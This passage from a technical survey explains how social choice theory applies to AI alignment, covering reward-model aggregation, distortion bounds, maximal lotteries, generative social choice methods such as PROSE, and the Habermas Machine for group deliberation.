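The annotators' choices have to determine only the weights θ. With 4,000 features there are 4,000 weights, whether there are ten possible responses or 10⁵⁰⁰. Once the features are known, one pass through T comparisons takes about T·d steps. If the weighted sum describes preferences correctly, standard statistical theory implies that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to d. Neither the number of steps nor the number of comparisons needed depends on m, the number of responses. Developers often train the features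 along with the weights, which adds many more parameters, but none specific to a single response.

The features also determine which responses count as different alternatives, because two responses with the same features always get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses in a cycle, where two thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If the first and third responses have the same features, the model has to predict an even split between them. More detailed features let the model score all three responses separately, but no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. By symmetry, the best fit then gives all three the same score, so the model predicts an even split for every pair.

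Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error always has two parts, one from treating different responses as the same and one from preferences that no single score can represent. Under a mild assumption, their lower bound on the first part falls as the features become more detailed, while their lower bound on the second rises. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

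### When a unanimous preference is reversed

If each response's score can be set independently, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. This can fail when the scores depend on shared weights. Suppose four annotators compare every pair of the responses below. Three of them rank the responses by detail plus courtesy, which gives the ballot abcd. The fourth ranks them by courtesy minus detail, which gives cdba.

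| Response | Detail | Courtesy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40 | 10 | 1.35 |
| b | 10 | 0 | 0.51 |
| c | 0 | 1 | −0.07 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four annotators value courtesy and prefer c to d, yet the fitted reward model scores c lower. Its weights are about 0.051 for detail and −0.068 for courtesy. The model gets this wrong because votes record which response an annotator prefers but not by how much. Response a has 40 more points for detail than d, and b has only 10 more, but each beats d by three votes to one. A positive weight on detail alone would predict a much larger majority for a. The negative weight on courtesy offsets this, since a is also the most courteous. The unanimous vote for c over d could have prevented the negative weight, but it has little influence because the two responses differ by only one point.

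Halpern and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues proved such failures are possible for a large family of fitting methods, including Bradley-Terry. The result does not show how often they happen in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy extended it to richer kinds of reward model than weighted sums. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy also showed that giving the comparisons suitable weights restores agreement with unanimous preferences, so a method can score unseen responses without this failure.

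### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda rule is sensitive to duplicates, and language models produce many responses that differ only in wording. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three groups of annotators. Forty percent rank the responses abc from best to worst, 30 percent cab and 30 percent bca. When an annotator compares two responses that are adjacent in their ranking, they pick the higher-ranked one about 91 percent of the time. The table shows how often each response wins.

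| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total after adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| b | 0.36 | – | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | – | 0.91 | 1.41 |

At first a has the highest total. But b usually beats c, and a usually loses to c, so adding an exact copy of c puts b ahead even though nobody's preferences have changed. Whoever generates the responses for comparison can therefore affect the outcome, much as an election organiser can by adding candidates.

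Procaccia and colleagues correct this by weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. If c and its copy share the weight that c had alone, the totals return to their original proportions. They prove that the weighted method is stable when developers add exact or near-duplicates. In a test, an OpenAI model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated annotators who cared about food, art or romance to different degrees. With the standard method, descriptions emphasising romance scored highest in the original dataset, but those emphasising art scored highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted method, the average scores hardly changed.

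The researchers built the test to show the problem, so it gives little evidence of how common the problem is. The correction also needs a measure of how similar two texts are, and different measures can give different results. Its proof assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses many times, but they often see a newly generated response only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative.

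### How much value comparisons can lose

A choice between two responses does not reveal how strongly the annotator prefers one to the other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this missing information can reduce the average value users receive. In their model, each user assigns each response x a value u(x) between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means that people more reliably choose what they value more. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could give users to the average value of the policy the method chooses.

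Suppose β is 5 and about 2.5 percent of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 97.5 percent value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The small group almost always chooses a, while the large group leans slightly against it. With the right group sizes, these effects cancel and every pair of responses splits the users exactly in half. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can tell a from the others, even with infinitely many users. But a has an average value of about 0.025, and each of the others has an average below 0.01.

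In general, no method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses. The Borda rule has a distortion of at most D², and for large β it can be as bad as roughly β, about twice D.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | D, the best possible guarantee | D², the upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
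| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because they reveal less about how strongly people prefer one response to another. When people sometimes choose the response they value less, the size of the minority indicates how close the two responses are in value. In the classical model, where people always choose what they value more, distortion grows at least as fast as √m for every randomised rule and m² for every deterministic rule, where m is the number of responses. With Bradley-Terry choices, the upper bounds on distortion depend on neither the number of responses nor the number of users.

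Asking the same people more questions can help more than asking new people. With only one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of person is, if preferences are weighted sums of features and some other conditions hold.

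The usual penalty for moving away from the original policy can make a reward model's results much worse. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses, a, b and c. Response c is popular and appears in nearly all comparisons, but the original policy almost never produces it, so the real choice is between a and b. Most users value a slightly and b not at all, while a tiny minority values b highly. This minority is just large enough for b to beat c slightly more often than a does. The scores fit the frequent comparisons with c at the expense of the rare ones between a and b, so b gets a higher score than a and the policy moves almost entirely to b. Yet the average value of a is higher than that of b by a factor that grows exponentially with β.

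### Lotteries over responses

A reward model has to put responses in order even when majorities form a cycle. A maximal lottery avoids this by giving each response a probability. If p(x) is the probability of x and M(x, y) is the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x, then the lottery has to satisfy

the sum of p(x)·M(x, y) over all x ≥ 0, for every response y.

On average, then, at least as many people prefer the lottery's response to y as prefer y. Von Neumann's theorem on two-player zero-sum games implies that such a lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1. In the example with three groups of annotators, the probabilities are about 42 percent for a, 15 percent for b and 42 percent for c. If an exact copy of c were added, c's probability would be split between the two and the probabilities of a and b would not change,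 although Halpern and colleagues note that a near-duplicate can still affect the result.

With m listed responses, the conditions for a maximal lottery form a linear program with m unknowns, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Maximal lotteries therefore follow majority preferences without the search through rankings that makes Kemeny's rule hard to compute. However, the outcome is partly random, which may be acceptable for a chatbot but less so for a presidential election.

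Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries achieve the best possible distortion, D. Their proof uses a straight-line bound on the curve σ. For any values u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β·(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β·(u/4 − ℓ·v), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

Let u be a user's value for the lottery's response and v that user's value for the response with the highest average value. The lottery wins this comparison at least half the time, so the average of the left-hand side is at least 0. The average of u is therefore at least 4ℓ times the average of v, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D. The proof for Borda uses the bound twice, so D appears squared.

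This guarantee assumes accurate estimates of people's preferences, which require more comparisons as the number of responses grows. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a bound for a method that asks each user to compare one pair. With m responses, the required number of users grows roughly in proportion to m(m − 1)/2 if the pairs are random, or to m − 1 if one response in each pair comes from the current policy. The table shows how many users are enough to ensure, with 99 percent probability, that no fixed lottery beats the result by more than ten percentage points.

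| Responses | Random pairs | Pairs chosen with the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 million | 570,000 |
| 1,000 | 48 billion | 95 million |

These are upper bounds, so fewer users may be enough. They do not depend on the size of the population, but with 1,000 responses and random pairs, the bound is several times the number of people alive.

Brodkey and colleagues designed the method for AI systems that know something about their users and can give different groups different lotteries. As the number of comparisons grows, the guarantee approaches D for every group at once, even when groups overlap. The required number of users grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but including a group that makes up 1 percent of the population requires about 100 times as many users in total as treating everyone as a single group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the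 distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when every group got the same lottery.

### Training a policy against itself

A linear program needs an unknown for each response, so it can't be used when the responses can't be listed. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to policies. A preference model, trained on people's comparisons, estimates which of two responses people would prefer. Training adjusts the AI model so that its responses more often beat those from its current or earlier versions. The goal is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. For one prompt with listed responses and no penalty, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

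With the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, there is exactly one equilibrium. Gölz and colleagues prove that its average value is at least 1/D of the best average value that any policy equally close to the original could achieve. This holds for any original policy and any strength of penalty, so the method avoids the exponential losses that using a reward model can cause.

However, the proof covers one prompt at a time and assumes that the policy can take any form. Its bound on the sampling error also depends on how often the least common response appears in comparisons. If m responses are equally common, the number of comparisons has to be much larger than m², which is impossible for 10⁵⁰⁰ texts. In practice, a neural network has to infer most preferences from similar cases, and the theorem doesn't cover the errors this introduces. It also doesn't show that self-play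 between neural networks reaches the equilibrium. The result is a good reason to aim for the equilibrium when responses are unlimited, but it doesn't guarantee what a trained model will do.

### Voting with models of 1.3 million people

An earlier system kept a separate model of each person. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people who visited Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each alternative has 23 features, such as the numbers of children, athletes and dogs, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Some features, such as age, can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible alternatives, but a car would face only a few at once.

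The system estimates 23 weights for each person from that person's choices, using a model much like Bradley-Terry. It then averages the weights over everyone, which requires adding about 30 million numbers once, before any car is on the road. In an emergency, it computes a weighted sum for each available alternative and picks the alternative with the highest sum. This takes 23 multiplications per alternative, no matter how many people the weights came from.

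The choice of voting rule also makes almost no difference under the averaged model. The model represents an imaginary electorate in which, if a has a higher score than b, any ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring alternative then wins or ties for first under every rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and never penalises an alternative for moving up a ballot. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all qualify. If no other alternative has the same score, it is also a Condorcet winner, so it wins under the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules and can be identified from the scores without a search.

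Voting rules that are generally hard to compute become easy here because averaging produces a single set of weights, which cannot reproduce any cycles in the actual voters' majority preferences. To measure what averaging loses, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the system's choices with Borda winners estimated from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of tests with two alternatives and 95.1 percent with ten.

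These figures don't show that the individual models were accurate. The average person made only about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In simulations with ten features and 20 voters, the learned models produced the right winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 comparisons per person and 92.4 percent with 100. More comparisons per person would improve the individual models but would not make the group more representative, since visitors to the website were not a random sample of the population. Some visitors may also have answered carelessly.

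Kim and colleagues later improved predictions on the same data by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, so each person's answers help estimate everyone else's weights. Lee and colleagues applied the approach to a food charity in Pittsburgh, where the alternatives were hundreds of organisations that could receive a donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) develops the theory of which voting rules suit such models.

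*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also gives each person a set of weights, but compares systems by their effects on people. It summarises all of a system's decisions as its impact, a list with one number for each feature. A person's benefit from the system is the weighted sum of these numbers, using that person's weights. Finding the system with the highest total benefit is then a linear optimisation problem, and the organisers can add limits on the harm to any person or group.

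The same framework covers random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by misreporting their weights under this rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single system can reproduce the rule's average effects without drawing a person at random. They tested several such rules on people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, AI responses and trolley problems. The results depend on each person's preferences being a weighted sum of the chosen features. Adding features makes this assumption more plausible but requires each person to answer more questions.

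## Generating the alternatives with a language model

A language model can write new statements on request, so a group can search for good ones without listing every possible statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a voting method built on this idea. The method collects people's opinions in their own words and produces a slate of k statements to represent them. It works like a committee rule, except that every statement anyone could write is a candidate.

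### Two queries and a guarantee

The algorithm learns about statements through two kinds of query, both answered by a language model:

- A discriminative query takes a person and a statement, and returns the rating that the person would give the statement.
- A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

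If r equals the size of the group, the generative query looks for a statement that nobody in the group rates low. If r is 1, the statement only has to please one person.

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. The algorithm matches each of the n people to one of the k statements on the slate, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down). The slate violates the guarantee if, for some level, a group of at least n/k people all rate the same other statement at or above that level and their own matched statements below it. The other statement can be any possible statement, including one nobody has written.

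Suppose 12 people disagree about traffic in their town centre and want a slate of three statements, so each statement should represent four people. People 1 to 5 want fewer cars, people 6 to 9 want more parking, and people 10 to 12 want better buses. They rate statements from 0 to 6. In each round, the algorithm makes a generative query with r = 4 for the remaining people, matches the new statement to the four who rate it highest, and removes those four people.

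| Round | People left | New statement | Fourth-highest rating | People matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 12 | Close the centre to cars | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 5 to 12 | Build a car park by the station | 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 5, 10, 11, 12 | Run a bus every ten minutes | 4 | 5, 10, 11, 12 |

Person 5 rates the first statement 5 and the third 4, so would rather be matched to the first. This does not violate the guarantee, because one person is too few to claim a statement.

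The same reasoning works for any number of people. Suppose n/k people all rate some statement at 5 or more, but the algorithm matches them all to statements they rate below 5. The whole group was still present at the start of the round that removed the first of them, so the generative query must have found a statement that at least n/k people rated 5 or more. The algorithm matched that statement only to people who rated it 5 or more, including the first member of the group, which contradicts the assumption.

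The example takes three generative queries and 12 + 8 + 4 = 24 discriminative ones. Choosing five statements for 100 people takes five generative queries and 300 discriminative ones. These numbers do not depend on how many possible statements there are.

### Where the difficulty goes

Most of the computation happens in answering the generative query. Given a list of m statements, an algorithm could answer it by predicting how each of the n people would rate each statement, which takes about n·m predictions. Without a list, the language model has to write a good statement directly, and there is no general way to check that a better one doesn't exist.

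Answering the query also requires finding the right group of people. In the first round of the example, the query is for the best statement for any four of the 12 people, and there are 495 such groups. Choosing 20 people out of 100 gives about 5 × 10²⁰ groups, and n people form 2ⁿ groups of all sizes.

A prompt can describe only a limited number of people, so Fish and colleagues studied the problem of representing n people with a slate of k statements when each generative query can cover only some of them. If the limit is (n/k)·(1 − 1/k) people or fewer, no number of queries can guarantee representation. If it is n/8, the algorithm needs at least (2/k)·e^(n/(12k)) generative queries in the worst case. For a slate of ten, this lower bound is about 830 queries with 1,000 people and 3 × 10³⁵ with 10,000. Here a larger population makes the problem much harder even when the slate stays the same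 size.

The proofs rely on strange sets of opinions, in which almost every small group has a statement that its members like and everyone else dislikes. These statements hide the few that are popular with many people. Real opinions probably have more structure. Fish and colleagues measure this with the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of people in which every subset has a statement that only its members rate above some level. If d is finite, the algorithm can base each generative query on a random sample of people, whose size is on the order of

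k⁴·(d + log(k/δ)),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The sample does not grow with n. The algorithm still predicts the ratings of everyone who is left, but this takes at most n·k discriminative queries.

The number of possible statements has little effect on the result of this formula. A vocabulary of a million words allows 10⁶⁰⁰ texts of 100 words, but d is at most about 2,000 because it grows with the logarithm of the number of texts. Even so, ignoring the constant factor, a slate of five would need about 1.25 million people in each sample. If people's opinions differ along only three dimensions, d is 4, and the sample falls to about 12,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Sampling removes the dependence on the size of the population, but the sample needed for the guarantee is still too large to fit in most prompts.

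In practice, Fish and colleagues look for people with similar opinions instead of trying all groups. GPT-4o rates how closely each person agrees with 50 points taken from the participants' answers, which places everyone in a 50-dimensional space. With 100 people and five statements, a clustering algorithm first divides the people into five groups of 20. The program adds four smaller groups, each containing a randomly chosen person and their nearest neighbours. GPT-4o writes a statement for each of the nine groups, and the program uses discriminative queries to find the statement whose 20th-highest rating among all 100 people is greatest. The program tries only nine groups instead of 5 × 10²⁰, but the proof no longer applies because the best group may not be one of the nine.

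### A survey on abortion

Fish and colleagues tested the method in August 2024 with 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and vote in the 2020 presidential election. The participants answered open questions about abortion, summarised their position in three sentences and rated five example statements. From these answers, the algorithm produced five new statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but also the view that it should be legal in cases of special hardship.

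A second sample of 100 people then rated these statements and five others, which GPT-4o had written in response to a single prompt containing all the first participants' answers. For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| | Algorithm | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
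| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group that would prefer a statement from the other slate | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts groups as the guarantee defines them, and a group of 20 people would violate it. Neither slate comes close to a violation, but this test checks each slate against only the five statements on the other. The single prompt did nearly as well as the algorithm, so much of the result may come from the language model's general knowledge of opinions about abortion, a topic that appears often in its training data.

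The queries were fairly accurate. The model's predictions of ratings it had not seen were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7 percent of the time. To test the generative queries, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of four participants. In 79 percent of the groups, the best of four generated statements had a higher minimum predicted rating than any of the participants' own statements. Errors in these predictions could have affected both the choice of statement and its evaluation.

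### Slates from imperfect queries

The original guarantee assumes perfect answers. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extend it to imperfect ones, and limit the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. If 80 people share 160 words, each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. A view shared by 90% of the people therefore gets about 90% of the text.

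Their algorithm starts at the highest rating and works downwards. At each level, it looks for statements of different lengths and adds one if enough of the remaining people would rate it that highly to pay for its words. Four numbers describe the errors:

- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- δ is how far supporters' ratings of a generated statement may fall below the level requested.
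- γ is the share of the possible supporters that a generated statement is sure to attract.
- μ measures how much of the permitted length the model makes use of when it searches. At 0.8, it may miss good statements that use more than 80 percent of the words allowed.

Boehmer and colleagues prove that errors weaken the guarantee in two ways. A group has to be 1/(γμ) times as large to be sure of representation, and its members may be matched to statements they rate up to 2β + δ levels lower than the original guarantee allows. β is doubled because the model may underrate the statement a group wants and overrate the one it gets. With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.8, a group has to be 1.56 times as large, and the loss can be up to three levels.

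No algorithm can improve on the loss of 2β + δ levels, and the factor for group size is close to the best possible when the slate has many statements. If β = 2 and δ = 1, the loss is five levels, which is the whole range of a scale from 1 to 6, so the theorem guarantees nothing. β is the largest error for any person and any statement, so it could be 2 even if the model's average error is small. Better models should reduce these errors, but for now experiments are more informative than the theorem.

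Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on four sets of texts. Three contain 80 patients' reviews of drugs, two for birth control and one for obesity. The fourth contains comments by 41 people in a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE needs only such texts, not surveys or example ratings. The table shows the average rating, from 1 to 6, of people's matched statements. The percentages in brackets are the share of 100 other generated statements that revealed a violation of the original guarantee.

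| Method | Birth control, all ratings equally common | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| One statement per cluster of similar texts | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
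| Single prompt with all the texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| Single prompt with only the topic | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE has the highest average and the fewest violations in every column, although two of its leads on the obesity reviews are too small to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Its advantage over a single prompt is larger than in the abortion survey, perhaps because the model knows less about these people's views. But GPT-4o rated the statements, rather than patients or residents. The rating prompt is different from the one PROSE uses and more expensive, but the two may still share some biases.

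PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes per data set and processed between 9.6 and 25.4 million input tokens. That is a lot for at most 80 people, but far less than searching all 2⁸⁰ possible groups would require.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can support. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested it on British political questions, mostly in groups of about five. Each participant writes a short opinion. A language model drafts group statements, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them. The participants then rank a few of the drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select new drafts.

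*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system samples 16 drafts and keeps the winner of a simulated election. It does this four times, and the participants then rank the four winners. Both stages use the Schulze rule, which elects a Condorcet winner if there is one and runs in polynomial time. With five voters and 16 alternatives, even a Kemeny ranking would be quick to compute, so the system is limited by the quality of the drafts rather than by computation.

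In 75 groups, participants compared the system's statement with one by a human mediator, who had been promised a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. They chose the system's statement 56 percent of the time. In other groups, participants preferred the version revised after their criticisms to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed more to the high approval than any other part of the system, so choosing among many drafts improved on asking a model for one.

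To include more people, the same paper suggests that a thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and a final round would combine the results from the ten clusters. That would take 111 small deliberations instead of one large one. Nobody has shown that this works, and a minority spread thinly across the tables might lose at every table. *Habermolt* (2026) raises a different limit: participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf.

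### A veto over unlimited statements

Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze rule is a poor way to find common ground, because a slim majority can impose a statement that a large minority hates. They propose the proportional veto core instead, under which a group of 30 percent of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same 70 percent of the alternatives to it.

With unlimited statements, "70 percent of the alternatives" needs a definition. Chooi and colleagues define a set's share of the alternatives as the probability that a language model, given a fixed prompt, writes a statement from that set. They also allow a tolerance ε, so the group has to agree on more than 70 percent plus ε. Their algorithm samples statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter and removes that voter's least favourite remaining statement until one is left.

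The required number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of voters or the number of possible statements. For ε = 0.1 and a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 statements and as many turns by random voters. The first voter would have to find the worst of 12,000 statements. If the voters compared two statements at a time, they would need about 74 million comparisons in total, so models of the voters would probably have to make them.

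Writing an acceptable statement is easier than identifying it. With 99 percent probability, a sample of 46 statements contains one that no group can block. For the same ε, the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts contain one with a probability of at least 81 percent. But Chooi and colleagues prove that any method of identifying such a statement needs on the order of 1/ε² samples in the worst case.

Much smaller samples worked well in simulations. An OpenAI model simulated 100 voters and wrote a statement for each, and the voting rules used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The table shows the average tolerance needed to keep the winner from being blocked, so lower numbers are better.

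| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0142 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0108 |

The Schulze rule did well on this measure, though not as well as the veto rule, so the danger of a majority overriding a minority seems to have been small in these elections. Plurality did worse than choosing at random.

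Two other approaches avoid voting on a list of complete statements. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) plans the text as a sequence of collective decisions, one for each token. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) selects k simulated people for each prompt so that their answers proportionally represent the population's views.

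### Who sets the agenda

If a language model writes the alternatives, whoever trains and prompts it can influence the result before anyone votes. A fair voting rule doesn't prevent this, because it can only choose from the statements it receives. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that people may not feel represented by the drafts on offer, and that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism to make the drafts diverse beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

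The choice of goal also matters. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's training data, targets and aggregation method all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Volpe objects to consensus as a goal, and argues that Habermas never meant deliberation to be steered towards it.

Chooi and colleagues provide some evidence of bias. They asked a model to write a compromise on abortion, given 20 people's statements. For a mixed population, the compromise needed an average tolerance of 0.0055. When all the voters were conservative, it needed 0.23, which was worse than the 0.18 for a randomly chosen voter's statement. Adding descriptions of the voters reduced the figure to 0.11, while the veto rule, which chose among the voters' own statements, achieved 0.0013. The voters were simulated, but the result suggests that a model's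 compromise can be far from a particular group's common ground.

One remedy is to generate the drafts from the participants' own views. Tessler and colleagues recommend that drafts reflect majority and minority opinions in proportion, and Chooi and colleagues suggest writing from the perspective of a randomly chosen voter. This is especially important for the veto core, where each group's power depends on how often the model writes each statement. If voters are evenly split between two statements and the model writes one of them 60 percent of the time, only that one remains in the core at a tolerance of 0.05. The Schulze rule is less sensitive to repetition, because adding exact copies of a statement does not help or harm it. But Chooi and colleagues point out that ignoring repetition can protect a fringe view. If a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a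 minority, a slight majority for the insult is enough to elect it.

Participants can also correct the agenda. In the Habermas Machine they criticise the winning draft, and Tessler and colleagues stress that its statements are proposals that people can reject. Participants preferred the revised statements, which shows that criticism has some effect. The right to reject a proposal protects them less, because people who need a decision may accept a poor compromise if they never see a better one.

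Fish and colleagues propose a more precise safeguard, in which participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the generated slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a violation of the guarantee. A computer can check this by counting, for each statement and rating level, how many people rate the statement at or above that level and their matched statement below it. A biased model could then not suppress a view that a large enough group shares and somebody has put into words, but it could still leave out a compromise that nobody thought of. If everyone submits a statement and rates all of them, the check requires 10,000 ratings for 100 people and 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for 8 billion, so a large population could check only a sample of its own proposals.
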